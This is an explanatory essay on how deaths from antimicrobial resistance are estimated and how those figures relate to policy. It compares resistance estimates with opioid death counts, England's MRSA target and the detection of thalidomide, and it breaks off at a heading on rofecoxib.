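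International statistics keep only the underlying cause of each death, so a cancer patient who dies of sepsis after bacteria enter through her chemotherapy tube counts as a death from cancer. ICD-10 has codes for resistance, U82 to U84, and its successor, ICD-11, has a more detailed set, but coders can only add these to the code for the infection and cannot use them as the underlying cause, so the statistics omit them. Coders also cannot use them unless the death certificate mentions resistance.

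A London study suggests that death certificates rarely record resistance. Baltas and colleagues (2025), in *Antimicrobial resistance-attributable mortality in England*, reviewed 758 patients of one hospital trust who died in 2022. Infection contributed to 41.1% of the deaths, and the reviewers attributed 32 deaths to resistance. Only 20 of those 32 death certificates recorded an infection, and none recorded resistance.

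The same study shows that even experts with full medical records have to decide what counts as a death from resistance. In 18 of the 32 cases, the bacteria were of a kind that the first antibiotic had never been able to kill. They had not acquired any resistance, but the patient got the right drug too late or not at all. A definition limited to resistance against drugs that used to work would leave 14 deaths.

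England has tried to improve its death certificates. Doctors are expected to state on the certificate when a resistant infection contributed to a death, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. In November 2022, the Royal College of Pathologists' *Recording antimicrobial resistance on the Medical Certificate of Cause of Death* gave guidance to medical examiners, the senior doctors who check other doctors' certificates. Most of the London deaths came before that guidance, so they can't show whether it worked. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Death Certification* (Grandjean and Baltas, 2024) sets out the protocol for a larger English study.

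### The O'Neill review and its 10 million deaths

Early estimates covered single regions. One put deaths from resistant bacteria in the United States at 23,000 a year in 2013, and another at 33,110 in Europe in 2015, according to *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations*. The first widely quoted global figure came from the AMR Review, which the British prime minister commissioned in 2014 under the economist Jim O'Neill. The review estimated that at least 700,000 people a year were dying of drug-resistant illness. That total covered three bacteria (*S. aureus*, *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae*), tuberculosis, malaria and HIV.

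The review also projected that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Two consultancies, KPMG and RAND, did the modelling, and neither gave much detail about its methods, according to *Recent approaches in computational modelling for controlling pathogen threats*.

de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance by 2050?*, took apart the KPMG model, which produced the famous number. It started with bloodstream infections in a European surveillance network, in which large specialist hospitals were overrepresented, and applied their infection rates to whole countries. For countries outside the network, KPMG multiplied the European average by the population. It then multiplied infections by the share that were resistant, which selective testing tends to inflate.

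The next step, estimating infections of the lungs, wounds and urinary tract from bloodstream infections, had even weaker support. The model used ratios from two small studies. One, from Brooklyn, included 12 bloodstream infections with resistant *K. pneumoniae*, and the other, from a single Spanish hospital, included four with MRSA. The model then applied death rates of 0.2% to 30% per infection, taken from a European report that did not explain how it had derived them.

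The projection to 2050 also assumed that resistance would rise by 40 percentage points early on and then stay level, and that the number of infections would double. If 10% of infections with some bacterium are resistant today, those assumptions alone raise the number of resistant infections tenfold, because the resistant share rises to 50% while infections double. If 50% are resistant today, the number rises less than fourfold. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either assumption, and the review published its estimate of 10 million without a range of uncertainty.

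The review had called its numbers "broad brush estimates" and expected academics to improve on them. According to National Geographic, its final report argued that 10 million might be too low because the figure left out the added danger of operations such as hip replacements. But leaving out one category of harm doesn't make the assumptions about the others any sounder. The criticism of the projection was right, and it was consistent with accepting, as de Kraker and colleagues did, that resistance kills many people.

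### The five components

The 2022 burden study covered 23 kinds of bacteria and 88 combinations of bacterium and drug in 204 countries and territories. It divided the problem into five questions that existing records could help answer. In the example below, a country has 50,000 deaths a year.

1. How many deaths involved infection? The researchers started from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths by cause for every country. They kept every death with an infection as its underlying cause, and added deaths from other causes, such as cancer or injury, in which the patient had sepsis. If infection played a part in 20% of deaths, that leaves 10,000.
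2. What type of infection was it? The study used 12 main types, such as infections of the lungs and chest. If these make up 40%, that leaves 4,000 deaths.
3. Which pathogen caused it? Here the researchers had 157 million isolates and cases from 118 countries. If *K. pneumoniae* caused 25% of the lung infections that killed people, that leaves 1,000 deaths.
4. What share of infections with that pathogen were resistant? Laboratory results for 52.8 million isolates went into this component. In the example the share is 40%.
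5. How much does resistance add to the risk of death? The evidence was 511,870 patients for whom the researchers knew both the test result and whether the patient survived. In the example a resistant infection is 1.5 times as likely to kill as a treatable one.

The main source for the first two components was 121 million death records that listed contributing causes as well as the underlying one. A record was useful even if it did not name resistance, as long as it listed sepsis.

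### From 1,000 deaths to two estimates

The last two components turn the 1,000 deaths into attributable and associated ones. If R is the share of infections that are resistant and RR is the relative risk of death, the attributable share of deaths is:

R(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + R(RR − 1))

With R = 0.4 and RR = 1.5, this is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 16.7%, which gives 167 attributable deaths. The associated share is the proportion of people who died that had a resistant infection:

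R × RR ÷ (1 + R(RR − 1))

This is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 50%, which gives 500 associated deaths.

Suppose 3,000 people were infected with treatable bacteria and 2,000 with resistant ones. One in six of the first group died and one in four of the second, which is 500 deaths in each group. If the 2,000 resistant infections had been treatable, one in six of those patients, or 333, would still have died, so resistance itself accounts for the other 167 deaths. If those 2,000 people had never been infected, all 500 who died would have survived.

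Bacteria often resist several drugs at once, so the study grouped them into profiles, such as resistant to drugs A and C but not B. For each profile, it used the highest relative risk among the resisted drugs, then added up the estimates for all the profiles. The result is probably too low, because a patient whose infection resists three drugs has fewer treatment options than one whose infection resists only the most important of the three.

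Kevin Ikuta, one of the researchers, explained the choice between the two measures in CIDRAP's *Antimicrobial resistance far deadlier than thought, study finds*. He asked what would happen if all resistant bacteria vanished: "Do all those infections just disappear, or are they replaced by susceptible infections?" Nobody knows, but some evidence suggests that MRSA infections add to ordinary *S. aureus* infections rather than simply replacing them, which would put the true toll between the two figures. The better measure also depends on the remedy. Associated deaths are the better guide for a vaccine, which prevents the whole infection, and attributable deaths are better for a new antibiotic, which only makes the infection treatable.

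### What the 2022 study found

An estimated 1.27 million deaths were attributable to resistance (95% uncertainty interval 0.911 to 1.71 million), and 4.95 million were associated with it (3.62 to 6.57 million). Lung and chest infections accounted for more than 400,000 of the attributable deaths. MRSA was the only combination of bacterium and drug with more than 100,000 such deaths. Western sub-Saharan Africa had the highest attributable death rate, at 27.3 per 100,000 people, and Australasia the lowest, at 6.5.

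The ratio between the two global totals, 3.9, gives a rough average for the relative risk (RR) behind them. Dividing the second formula above by the first gives RR ÷ (RR − 1), which equals 3.9 when RR is about 1.34. In the models, then, a resistant infection is on average about a third more likely to kill than a treatable one, which implies that most people who die with a resistant infection would also have died of a treatable one.

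Headlines about the study varied depending on which total they used. By associated deaths, resistance would have been the world's third largest cause of death in 2019, after heart disease and stroke. By attributable deaths, it would have been twelfth, ahead of HIV and malaria. Both rankings need careful interpretation because resistance overlaps with the causes it is ranked against. The cancer patient with the infected tube, for example, is counted under both cancer and resistance.

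In Africa, whether antimicrobial resistance ranks above malaria and HIV as a cause of death can depend on the measure used. *Mortality burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in East Africa* (Adebisi, Alshahrani and Uwizeyimana, 2025) put deaths associated with resistance in six countries at 145 per 100,000 people, and concluded that this was well above the rates for malaria (56) and HIV (46) in sub-Saharan Africa. Its figure for deaths attributable to resistance was 35 per 100,000, which is below both.

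### Where the data run out

The models of sepsis and infection type used data from only 16 countries. Two-thirds of the about 127 million deaths in those data came from two countries in North America. South Asia, which had more estimated deaths attributable to resistance than any other large region in the study (389,000), accounted for 54 of the deaths in the data, all from one country.

The gap matters less because these models were not needed for deaths whose underlying cause was an infection. A child's death from pneumonia, for example, enters the calculation directly, and such deaths are common in poor countries. But the numbers for these deaths come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which has few records from those countries. For a later edition, the project's cause-of-death database held about 5,300 deaths from central sub-Saharan Africa over 32 years, compared with about 150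 million from western Europe.

The added risk of death from resistance is probably the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers had too little data to let it vary, so they assumed it was the same in every country, at every age and for every type of infection. About 87% of the test results used to estimate it came from North America and about 0.1% from sub-Saharan Africa, where they estimated that a fifth of attributable deaths occurred.

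Errors in this component affect attributable deaths far more than associated ones. In the example of 1,000 deaths:

| Assumption | Attributable deaths | Associated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0.4, RR = 1.5 | 167 | 500 |
| R = 0.4, RR = 1.2 | 74 | 444 |
| R = 0.2, RR = 1.5 | 91 | 273 |

Lowering the relative risk from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the estimate of attributable deaths by more than half, but the estimate of associated deaths by only about a tenth. Halving the share of infections that are resistant reduces both estimates by nearly half.

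It is hard to tell whether the assumption of equal risk makes the total too high or too low. The 2022 burden study suggests that it may understate deaths in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the stronger drugs that could save a patient with a resistant infection. This is plausible where patients can get the ordinary drugs, but the assumption overstates the risk from resistance where patients get no antibiotic at all, because resistance then makes no difference to them. Both situations exist in poor countries, sometimes in the same district.

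Other choices affect the estimate in a clearer direction. Selective testing inflates the share of isolates that appear resistant, as it does in GLASS. The researchers corrected for results from large specialist hospitals, but much of their data came from hospitals of mixed or unknown type. They also counted isolates with "intermediate" results as resistant, which raises the share further. The study left out resistant fungi, viruses and parasites, along with any bacteria and drugs outside its 88 combinations, which lowers the estimate.

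The uncertainty intervals account only partly for these problems, because they reflect scatter in the data but not the error that would result if an assumption shared by every run of the model were wrong.

In Europe, where records are good, the 2022 study's estimate can be compared with an outside one. For 11 combinations of bacterium and drug, an earlier study by Cassini and colleagues estimated about 30,000 deaths in the European Union in 2015. The 2022 study estimated 23,100 for western and central Europe in 2019, with an interval of 14,600 to 34,600. The two estimates agree fairly well, given that the studies used somewhat different countries and definitions. There is no similar check for Africa or South Asia.

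Estimates made this way can look like measurements once other researchers reuse them. Adebisi and colleagues pooled the study's figures for six East African countries as if they were six separate results. They found no variation between the countries beyond chance and described this as strong consistency. But all six figures came from one model that fills gaps with patterns from neighbouring countries, so they would agree even if the real death rates differed. Pooling also gave the regional average a narrower range than any national figure, although it added no new data.

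### Criticism and the 2024 update

The 2022 study was peer reviewed, reported uncertainty intervals and described its assumptions, all of which de Kraker and colleagues had demanded of the O'Neill review. It could not meet their main demand, which was for surveillance of whole populations, including people who never reach a large hospital. They thought no global estimate would be reliable without such data. That seems too strict, because an estimate with a wide margin of error can still show that resistance kills on the scale of malaria or HIV. But their objection is a fair warning against using the figures to judge a single country's progress.

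In a commentary published with the study, Ramanan Laxminarayan, an economist and epidemiologist, argued that the true burden may be larger because surgery, chemotherapy and organ transplants depend on effective antibiotics. Resistance makes these treatments more dangerous and less valuable, and the death count does not include that loss. The researchers had listed the effect on surgery and transplants as a subject for future work.

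In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), the research network no longer assumed that the added risk of death was the same for every type of infection, but it still assumed that the risk was the same in every place and at every age. The models of sepsis and infection type drew on data from 23 countries, up from 16. The number of countries with no data for any component fell from 19 to seven.

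The revised estimates for 2019 were 1.20 million attributable deaths, down from 1.27 million, and 4.94 million associated deaths, down from 4.95 million. The update's estimates for 2021 were 1.14 million attributable deaths (1.00 to 1.28 million) and 4.71 million associated deaths (4.23 to 5.19 million). The table gives attributable deaths in thousands.

| Region | 2019, first estimate | 2019, revised | 2021 | 2050, forecast |
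|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,270 | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,910 |
| South Asia | 389 | 356 | 335 | 604 |
| Southeast and East Asia, Oceania | 254 | 271 | 270 | 428 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 255 | 227 | 209 | 323 |
| High-income countries | 141 | 131 | 125 | 192 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 84 | 82 | 78 | 148 |
| Central and Eastern Europe, Central Asia | 74 | 69 | 64 | 83 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 68 | 65 | 60 | 133 |

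It is reassuring that the new data changed the estimates only slightly, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the same network used the same framework both times. The fall between 2019 and 2021 may not last. Masks and distancing reduced the spread of bacteria during the pandemic, and COVID-19 killed some frail people who might otherwise have died of a bacterial infection.

### Thirty years of nearly flat deaths

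According to the 2024 update, associated deaths had risen by only 163,000 between 1990 and 2019, from 4.78 to 4.94 million a year. This seems to contradict the idea of a growing crisis. The researchers estimated how much each factor would have changed the total on its own:

| Factor, 1990–2019 | Effect on yearly associated deaths |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing of the population | +792,000 |
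| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Change in types of infection | −181,000 |
| Change in the bacteria responsible | +227,000 |
| More of the bacteria resistant | +675,000 |

The share of sepsis deaths associated with resistance rose from 29% to 35%, but vaccines, clean water and better care prevented so many infections and deaths that the total number of deaths from resistance hardly changed. Among children under five, attributable deaths fell by 60% between 1990 and 2021, while among people aged 70 and over they rose by about 90%. As with white midlife mortality in the United States, the size of the harm depends on the baseline. The total was close to its 1990 level, but it was hundreds of thousands of deaths a year higher than it would have been if sepsis deaths had fallen and resistance had stayed at its 1990 level.

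The early part of this trend is mostly reconstructed by models, which estimate resistance in the 1990s from later patterns and related information such as antibiotic use. Systematic monitoring of resistance began in the United States in 1996 and across Europe in 1998, and data from before 2000 are extremely sparse everywhere. Better modelling can't recover the missing baseline, because in most of the world nobody was keeping the isolates or the test results.

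### What the forecasts add

The update forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 (1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million associated deaths (6.85 to 9.65 million). Nearly all the growth comes from larger and older populations. The death rate per 100,000 people rises from 14.2 in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, but the age-adjusted rate falls to 12.4. The forecast assumes that no new resistant pathogen emerges, so it could easily be too low.

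The researchers compared their 8.22 million associated deaths with the O'Neill review's 10 million and found the review's figure "somewhat larger". This comparison understates the gap, because the review's figure is closer in meaning to attributable deaths. Its model multiplied resistant infections by the extra deaths due to resistance, and the 2022 burden study had treated the review's earlier figure of 700,000 as attributable deaths. The review's 10 million is more than five times the researchers' 1.91 million attributable deaths. The two forecasts cover different diseases, but the review's inclusion of malaria and HIV is unlikely to explain a difference of about eight million deaths.

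The review's estimate for its own time was closer to later findings. The 2022 study covered four of the review's six pathogens and attributed 670,000 deaths in 2019 to resistance in those four, close to the 700,000 that the review gave for all six. Given how the review reached its number, the match was probably due largely to luck. The projection has less support but is still cited. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a review article from June 2026, gives the 2021 estimates and then repeats that resistance could cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050.

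## Did better figures lead to action?

Governments promised to fight antimicrobial resistance years before anyone had a sound estimate of how many people it killed. For opioids, the count came first, and the main federal measures followed about ten years later. In both cases, the figures influenced officials' goals more than the timing of their actions. In England, the government tied a count of MRSA bloodstream infections to a target, and a much faster improvement followed, though researchers disagree about why.

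### From the opioid count to the federal response

| Date | Figure or measure | US overdose deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | CDC analysts publish the first national count of opioid painkiller deaths: 5,528 in 2002 | 34,425 |
| February 2007 | CDC reports on accidental poisoning deaths up to 2004 | 36,010 |
| April 2011 | The White House issues a plan against prescription drug abuse | 41,340 |
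| November 2011 | CDC announces an epidemic, citing 14,800 painkiller deaths in 2008 | 41,340 |
| November 2015 | Case and Deaton publish their midlife paper | 52,404 |
| March 2016 | CDC publishes a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain | 63,632 |
| October 2017 | The federal government declares a public health emergency | 70,237 |

Counting deaths had changed what CDC's specialists knew by 2006, but wider recognition took longer. When CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, announced the epidemic in 2011, he said that prescription painkillers were killing more Americans than heroin and cocaine combined. Paulozzi and colleagues had made a similar comparison five years earlier. Since then, recorded deaths had nearly tripled, and the head of the agency was now making the comparison. The White House had already put "epidemic" in the title of its plan seven months before Frieden's announcement.

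The midlife paper came too late to prompt the prescribing guideline. CDC had presented draft recommendations in September 2015, two months before Case and Deaton published, and in October President Obama had ordered federal agencies to train their prescribers. The paper may have helped win support for the treatment money that Congress approved in 2016, but overdose deaths were rising so fast by then that the paper's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the deaths themselves.

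Officials did cite figures as their reasons. In the guideline, CDC cited more than 165,000 deaths from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2014, and 259 million prescriptions in 2012, enough to give every American adult a bottle of pills. In July 2017 a presidential commission asked for an emergency declaration. It said that 142 Americans were dying of overdoses every day, a toll equal to that of the September 11 attacks every three weeks. The comparison described a slow harm in terms of a sudden event. When President Trump announced the emergency, he talked about his brother's alcoholism and cited 64,000 deaths in the previous year, which matches a provisional count NCHS had recently published.

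These reasons would have supported action much earlier. Between 2006 and 2016 federal officials had a count of opioid deaths, but many doctors believed they had been undertreating pain, and drug companies and some patient groups opposed limits on prescribing. CDC had planned to publish its opioid prescribing guideline in January 2016 but postponed it after critics objected to how the agency had drafted it.

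Washington State moved faster on much less evidence. In *Opioid Dosing Trends and Mortality in Washington State Workers' Compensation, 1996–2002*, Franklin, Mai and colleagues (2005) reviewed injured workers' records and found 32 deaths that were definitely or probably accidental opioid overdoses. In 2007 state agencies issued a guideline that advised doctors to seek a specialist's opinion before exceeding a set daily dose. Franklin was also medical director of the state department that insured these workers, which gave him some control over their prescriptions. That probably explains why the state acted on 32 deaths within two years, when thousands of deaths in the national file had not had that effect in nine.

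The amount of opioids prescribed per person had already fallen by 18% between 2010 and 2015, before CDC issued its 2016 prescribing guideline. *Opioid Prescribing in the United States Before and After the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2016 Opioid Guideline* (Bohnert, Guy and Losby, 2018) found that prescriptions were falling by about 23 per 100,000 people each month before the guideline and by about 57 afterwards. The guideline seems to have sped up a decline that doctors, states and insurers had begun. But it addressed prescription opioids, the harm CDC had counted in 2006, and by 2016 illicit fentanyl was causing most of the growth in deaths. Annual overdose deaths passed 100,000 in 2021.

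The emergency declaration had less effect on its own. It loosened some rules, such as those on prescribing addiction treatment by video. But the fund it opened held only about $57,000, so any large sum had to come from Congress.

### A resistance plan that came before the estimates

The WHO's member states adopted their first Global Action Plan on drug resistance at the World Health Assembly in May 2015. GLASS had not yet collected any data, and the 2022 burden study was almost seven years away. Delegates had decades of warnings from doctors, the WHO's patchy surveillance report of 2014 and the O'Neill review's rough projection of 10 million deaths. That was enough for countries to agree that resistance was dangerous and to promise national plans. According to KBC, 79 countries reported having a plan in 2017 and 173 did in 2026.

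The burden study made a numerical target possible by providing a baseline, which did not exist in 2015. In September 2024, world leaders at the United Nations pledged to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance 10% by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million, as Obinna (2026) reports in *AMR*. The WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) repeats the target and credits the research network behind the estimates with improving knowledge of the burden.

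The target means 495,000 fewer deaths a year, or about 4.46 million in 2030. It has several weaknesses:

- The 2024 update put associated deaths in 2021 at 4.71 million. By that estimate, almost half the promised reduction had happened three years before leaders promised it, and the pandemic may explain much of the fall.
- The uncertainty interval for the baseline runs from 3.62 to 6.57 million. It is about six times as wide as the reduction itself, so a change in the model could decide whether governments appear to succeed.
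- Population growth and ageing added about 87,000 associated deaths a year between 1990 and 2019. If they kept doing so until 2030, other changes would have to prevent nearly 1.5 million deaths a year for the total to fall by 495,000.

Estimates of associated deaths depend less on the weakest part of the model, the added risk of death from resistance. A target based on them also gives countries credit for clean water and vaccines, which prevent infections whether or not the bacteria are resistant. But for the same reason, governments could meet the target while a growing share of bacteria became resistant.

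News reports can also attach a false trend to a well-known figure. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* gives the 1.14 million attributable deaths correctly, then describes them as "a more than six-fold increase over the last decade". The research network found no such increase. Its estimate for 2021 was slightly lower than its estimate for 2019, and associated deaths had barely grown in thirty years.

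### The promises of 2024 in late 2026

| Promise or target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10% fewer associated deaths by 2030 | Officials still cite estimates for 2021 |
| Funded national plans in at least 60% of countries by 2030 | 22% report both the necessary funding and full implementation |
| At least $100 million to start projects | The UN trust fund for resistance received $3.99 million in 2025 |
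| 80% of countries able to test for priority bacteria and fungi by 2030 | 36% report a suitably equipped national reference laboratory |
| An independent evidence panel in 2025 | Not yet launched in November 2026 |

The revised Global Action Plan is the clearest achievement. Member states decided in May 2025 to update the 2015 plan, partly to help them meet the death target (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). They adopted the new version in May 2026 (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). It runs to 2036 and puts more weight on preventing infections. Health Policy Watch notes that it is not legally binding, although the WHO's director-general will report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031.

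Adoption had stalled in February 2026 because Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected to a technology transfer clause that would have limited the sharing of patents and manufacturing knowledge to "voluntary and mutually agreed" terms. More precise death estimates could not have settled that dispute, since it was about who controls the medicines.

Funding has fallen since the declaration. Donors gave the UN's resistance trust fund $5.80 million in 2024, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025), and 31% less in 2025, according to the edition published in 2026. The fund had received $34.5 million by the end of 2025. If all of that counted towards the $100 million and donors kept giving at the 2025 rate, the total would reach only about $54 million by the end of 2030. Money could come through other routes, but participants at a meeting described in ReAct's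 *Closing the gap* thought that the fund still had to explain to donors what it offers.

Estimates of how many countries fund their own plans depend on the question asked. According to the WHO's draft plan, 10% of countries had dedicated domestic funding in 2024, while Health Policy Watch cites 29% with costed and budgeted plans. Both figures rely mostly on governments' own answers, and neither is near 60%. Ghana's health minister said that the country's commitment must not end with Britain's Fleming Fund grant, and that his ministry would try to put the work into its own budget if resources allowed, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Ghana steps up efforts to combat antimicrobial resistance* (2026).

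Setting up the evidence panel has also been slow. A group advising the UN secretary-general recommended it in 2019, according to *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)* by the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, which serves the WHO and the UN-linked agencies for food, the environment and animal health. The 2024 declaration invited these agencies to establish the panel in 2025. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) records that they planned to launch it on 10 December that year, but the event on that date only advanced discussions about it, according to the secretariat's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*.

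The WHO's draft plan of May 2026 lists the panel among existing bodies, but United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) still called it "forthcoming" in September. In November, Obinna reported that officials expected to launch it at a ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria, on 6 to 8 December. The conference had also been delayed from June, the original date given in allAfrica's *Nigeria to Host Landmark Global AMR Summit Amid Rising Drug Resistance Concerns*. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, describes budget cuts and questions about leadership at the UN bodies responsible.

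Nigeria has at least followed an estimate of deaths from drug resistance with an attempt to measure the problem. Its national plan puts deaths in 2019 at 64,500 attributable to resistance and 263,400 associated with it. But the health minister, Muhammad Pate, admitted that gaps in surveillance make accurate national figures hard to produce, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Admits Gaps in Tracking Drug-Resistant Infections*. In December 2025 Nigeria began its first nationally representative survey, which will cover about 35,000 patients with suspected bloodstream infections at 40 to 45 randomly chosen health facilities. Random selection avoids relying on the large hospitals that dominate most resistance data. But the survey will need good laboratories, and researchers who assessed 302 Nigerian laboratories judged only 7.3% fully ready for surveillance.

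### England's MRSA target

From April 2001, England required every NHS trust that ran acute hospitals to report its MRSA bloodstream infections. The reporting brought no improvement in the first three years. Trusts recorded more than 7,200 cases in the year to March 2002 and about 7,700 in the year to March 2004.

In November 2004 the health secretary, John Reid, told the NHS to halve the number by March 2008. The government published each trust's cases and sent improvement teams to struggling hospitals. The Health Act 2006 added a code of practice on infection control, which inspectors could enforce. Cases fell to about 4,450 in the year to March 2008. The quarterly count had roughly halved by that spring, so the NHS met the target on time or very nearly. Cases then fell to about 2,900 in the year to March 2009 and fewer than 1,500 in the year to March 2011.

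A target gives managers a reason to make the number look better, and the easiest way would have been to take fewer blood cultures. Two other counts suggest that this did not cause the fall in reported MRSA infections. Trusts also reported bloodstream infections with ordinary *S. aureus*, which the same blood cultures detect, and those did not fall along with MRSA. Death certificates in England and Wales that mentioned MRSA fell by 82%, from 1,652 in 2006 to 292 in 2012. Doctors leave resistance off many certificates, but such omissions would have had to become much more common in six years to produce that decline.

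The cause of the real decline is harder to identify. *Evaluation of the national Cleanyourhands campaign* (Stone, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) studied a hand-washing campaign in hospitals between 2004 and 2008. Purchases of soap and alcohol rub almost tripled, and MRSA bloodstream infections fell from 1.88 to 0.91 per 10,000 days of hospital care. MRSA also fell after the Health Act came into force and in the months after an improvement team's visit, which suggests outside pressure mattered.

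There is a competing, biological explanation for the fall in meticillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA). Wyllie, Walker and colleagues (2011) reported that MRSA in Oxfordshire hospitals began to decline before the hospitals stepped up infection control, and that some strains declined more than others. Better hygiene should hinder every strain, so part of the fall may have happened without any target. Hospitals were also cutting back on certain antibiotics, mainly to control *Clostridioides difficile* infection, and this may have removed an advantage that MRSA had over other bacteria.

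Every trust faced the same target, so there is no unaffected group of English hospitals to compare them with. The target probably sped up the decline, because hospitals changed what they did and the effects of inspection visits fit that explanation. It is unknown how much of the decline the target caused.

England later tried something similar with much less success. From 2011, trusts had to report *E. coli* bloodstream infections, and in 2016 the government aimed to halve the infections from *E. coli* and related bacteria that patients caught through health care. Total *E. coli* cases rose from about 32,000 in the year to March 2013 to about 43,000 in the year to March 2019. Most of these infections begin outside hospital, often in the urinary tract, so hospital managers had far less control over them.

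### Do figures cause action?

Governments needed figures to set the UN and MRSA targets, and they need them to find out whether a measure worked, but they did not need good figures to begin. The Food and Drug Administration put its strongest type of warning on OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, in 2001, five years before the first national count, and the WHO's members agreed on a resistance plan before anyone had measured the deaths properly. Many people who work on resistance go further and believe that figures are necessary. Iruka Okeke, a Nigerian microbiologist, argues in Global Strategy Lab's *Unpacking the Independent Panel on Evidence for Action Against AMR* that evidence lets people "keep score" and use early progress to win more. The Quadripartite secretariat says gaps in the evidence weaken the case for funding.

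All three cases suggest that better figures are not enough, though agencies can behave as if they were, answering each delay with another report. Federal opioid policy lagged far behind the count, MRSA infections did not fall during three years of mandatory reporting, and donors gave less to the resistance fund in the year after leaders adopted a target. Shobha Shukla, who chairs a network of journalists covering resistance, told the forum Obinna reported on that getting countries to recognize the problem was no longer the main challenge. She thought the harder task was securing money, laboratories and accountability.

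A more cynical view is that officials mostly use figures to justify decisions they have already made for other reasons. The dates lend this some support. CDC's guideline was in draft before the midlife paper came out, and the first Global Action Plan came seven years before the burden study estimated the toll. Down To Earth's *AMR Awareness Week*, a critical commentary, argues that the WHO has become better at producing reports and holding meetings than at turning commitments into action, which is what one would expect if figures had little influence on decisions.

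But ratification cannot explain why the measures targeted what they did. Officials could see from the opioid count that they should focus on prescribed painkillers, and therefore on doctors, which they could not have learned from the rising total of overdoses. The count later misled them because it did not separate prescribed opioids from illicit fentanyl. Figures seem to affect what a policy targets more than when it is adopted. They also affect the timing when the people who hold them have the power and responsibility to act, as in Washington State.

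### When a demand for better data delays action

If figures rarely prompt action, asking for better ones may only delay it. A company that sells a harmful product can always call for another study, and a minister who doesn't want to spend money can commission a survey. Even well-meant requests take time. Seven years after experts recommended an evidence panel on drug resistance, its supporters were still waiting for it to launch. Sometimes there is already plenty of research. GARDP's *Why the IPEA matters now* says that governments face countless scientific papers on resistance but have no trusted body to turn them into clear advice.

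Governments can act on partial evidence while they keep counting, as England did with MRSA. If they stop counting, they may not notice when the harm changes and their policy no longer fits it. Without drug names on death certificates, nobody could have seen from the national figures that fentanyl had overtaken prescription painkillers, and officials might have kept tightening prescriptions while other drugs caused most of the new deaths.

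Waiting for better figures makes sense only if a likely result would change the decision. If a labour ministry would ban the liver-damaging solvent whether it had killed 30 workers or 300, waiting for a survey to find the exact number only exposes more workers to it. Clean water and vaccines would likewise be worth buying whether resistance kills 0.9 million or 1.7 million people a year. But a Nigerian doctor choosing the first antibiotic for a child with a bloodstream infection needs local test results, because only they can show which drugs still work in that district.

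## When does a large harm stay hidden in the statistics?

A harm can affect tens of thousands of people without noticeably changing the national figures if it adds to a problem that was already common. The sedative thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 babies, but doctors found the cause by talking to only a few dozen families because the defect had been very rare before. The painkiller rofecoxib probably caused several times as many heart attacks in the United States alone, but they looked like any other heart attacks, and the drug stayed on sale for more than five years.

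### Thalidomide and a very rare defect

Thalidomide went on sale in the late 1950s, and companies marketed it in 46 countries as completely safe. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It could damage almost any part of the embryo if taken between about 20 and 36 days after fertilization (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The best-known result was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the body.

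*Every 200th German Baby “Deformed By”* (British United Press, 1962) reports that Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, put the rate of such defects before thalidomide at about one in 50,000 babies. In Hamburg in 1961 the rate was 0.17%, or about one in 590. A maternity hospital with 2,000 births a year would have gone from expecting one case every 25 years to seeing three or four a year, an increase its staff would notice without statistical analysis. In the same report, Lenz blames thalidomide for deformities in one of every 200 German babies, but that is three times the Hamburg rate and probably too high.

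The suspicion came from doctors in Germany and Australia who noticed the unusual limbs, not academic epidemiologists, according to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh. Lenz spent months visiting affected families without finding a culprit. On 11 November 1961 a mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, and the next day a father in another family also mentioned it, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. Lenz and a colleague later found that the mother had taken the drug in 41 of 46 cases, according to the University of Pittsburgh. William McBride had independently reached the same conclusion in Australia. The drug left the British market in November 1961 and most others by 1962.

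Interviews with mothers revealed the cause because the birth defect was so rare without thalidomide. Nearly every affected child's mother had taken the drug. Even so, the discovery came about four years after the drug's launch. The cases were scattered across many hospitals, and many countries began to monitor birth defects only after the disaster.

Even a very distinctive harm can stay hidden when analysts count it as part of a broad category. CDC started a programme to monitor birth defects in Atlanta in 1967, and researchers later calculated how quickly it would detect thalidomide if one pregnant woman in 1,000 took the drug. Defects of the kind thalidomide typically causes, in which the middle part of a limb is missing, would become about nine times as common, and the programme would detect the increase in about six months. If analysts counted all limb defects together, the same exposure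 would raise the total by only about 17%, and one standard method would take more than 50 years to detect the increase.

### Rofecoxib and ordinary heart attacks

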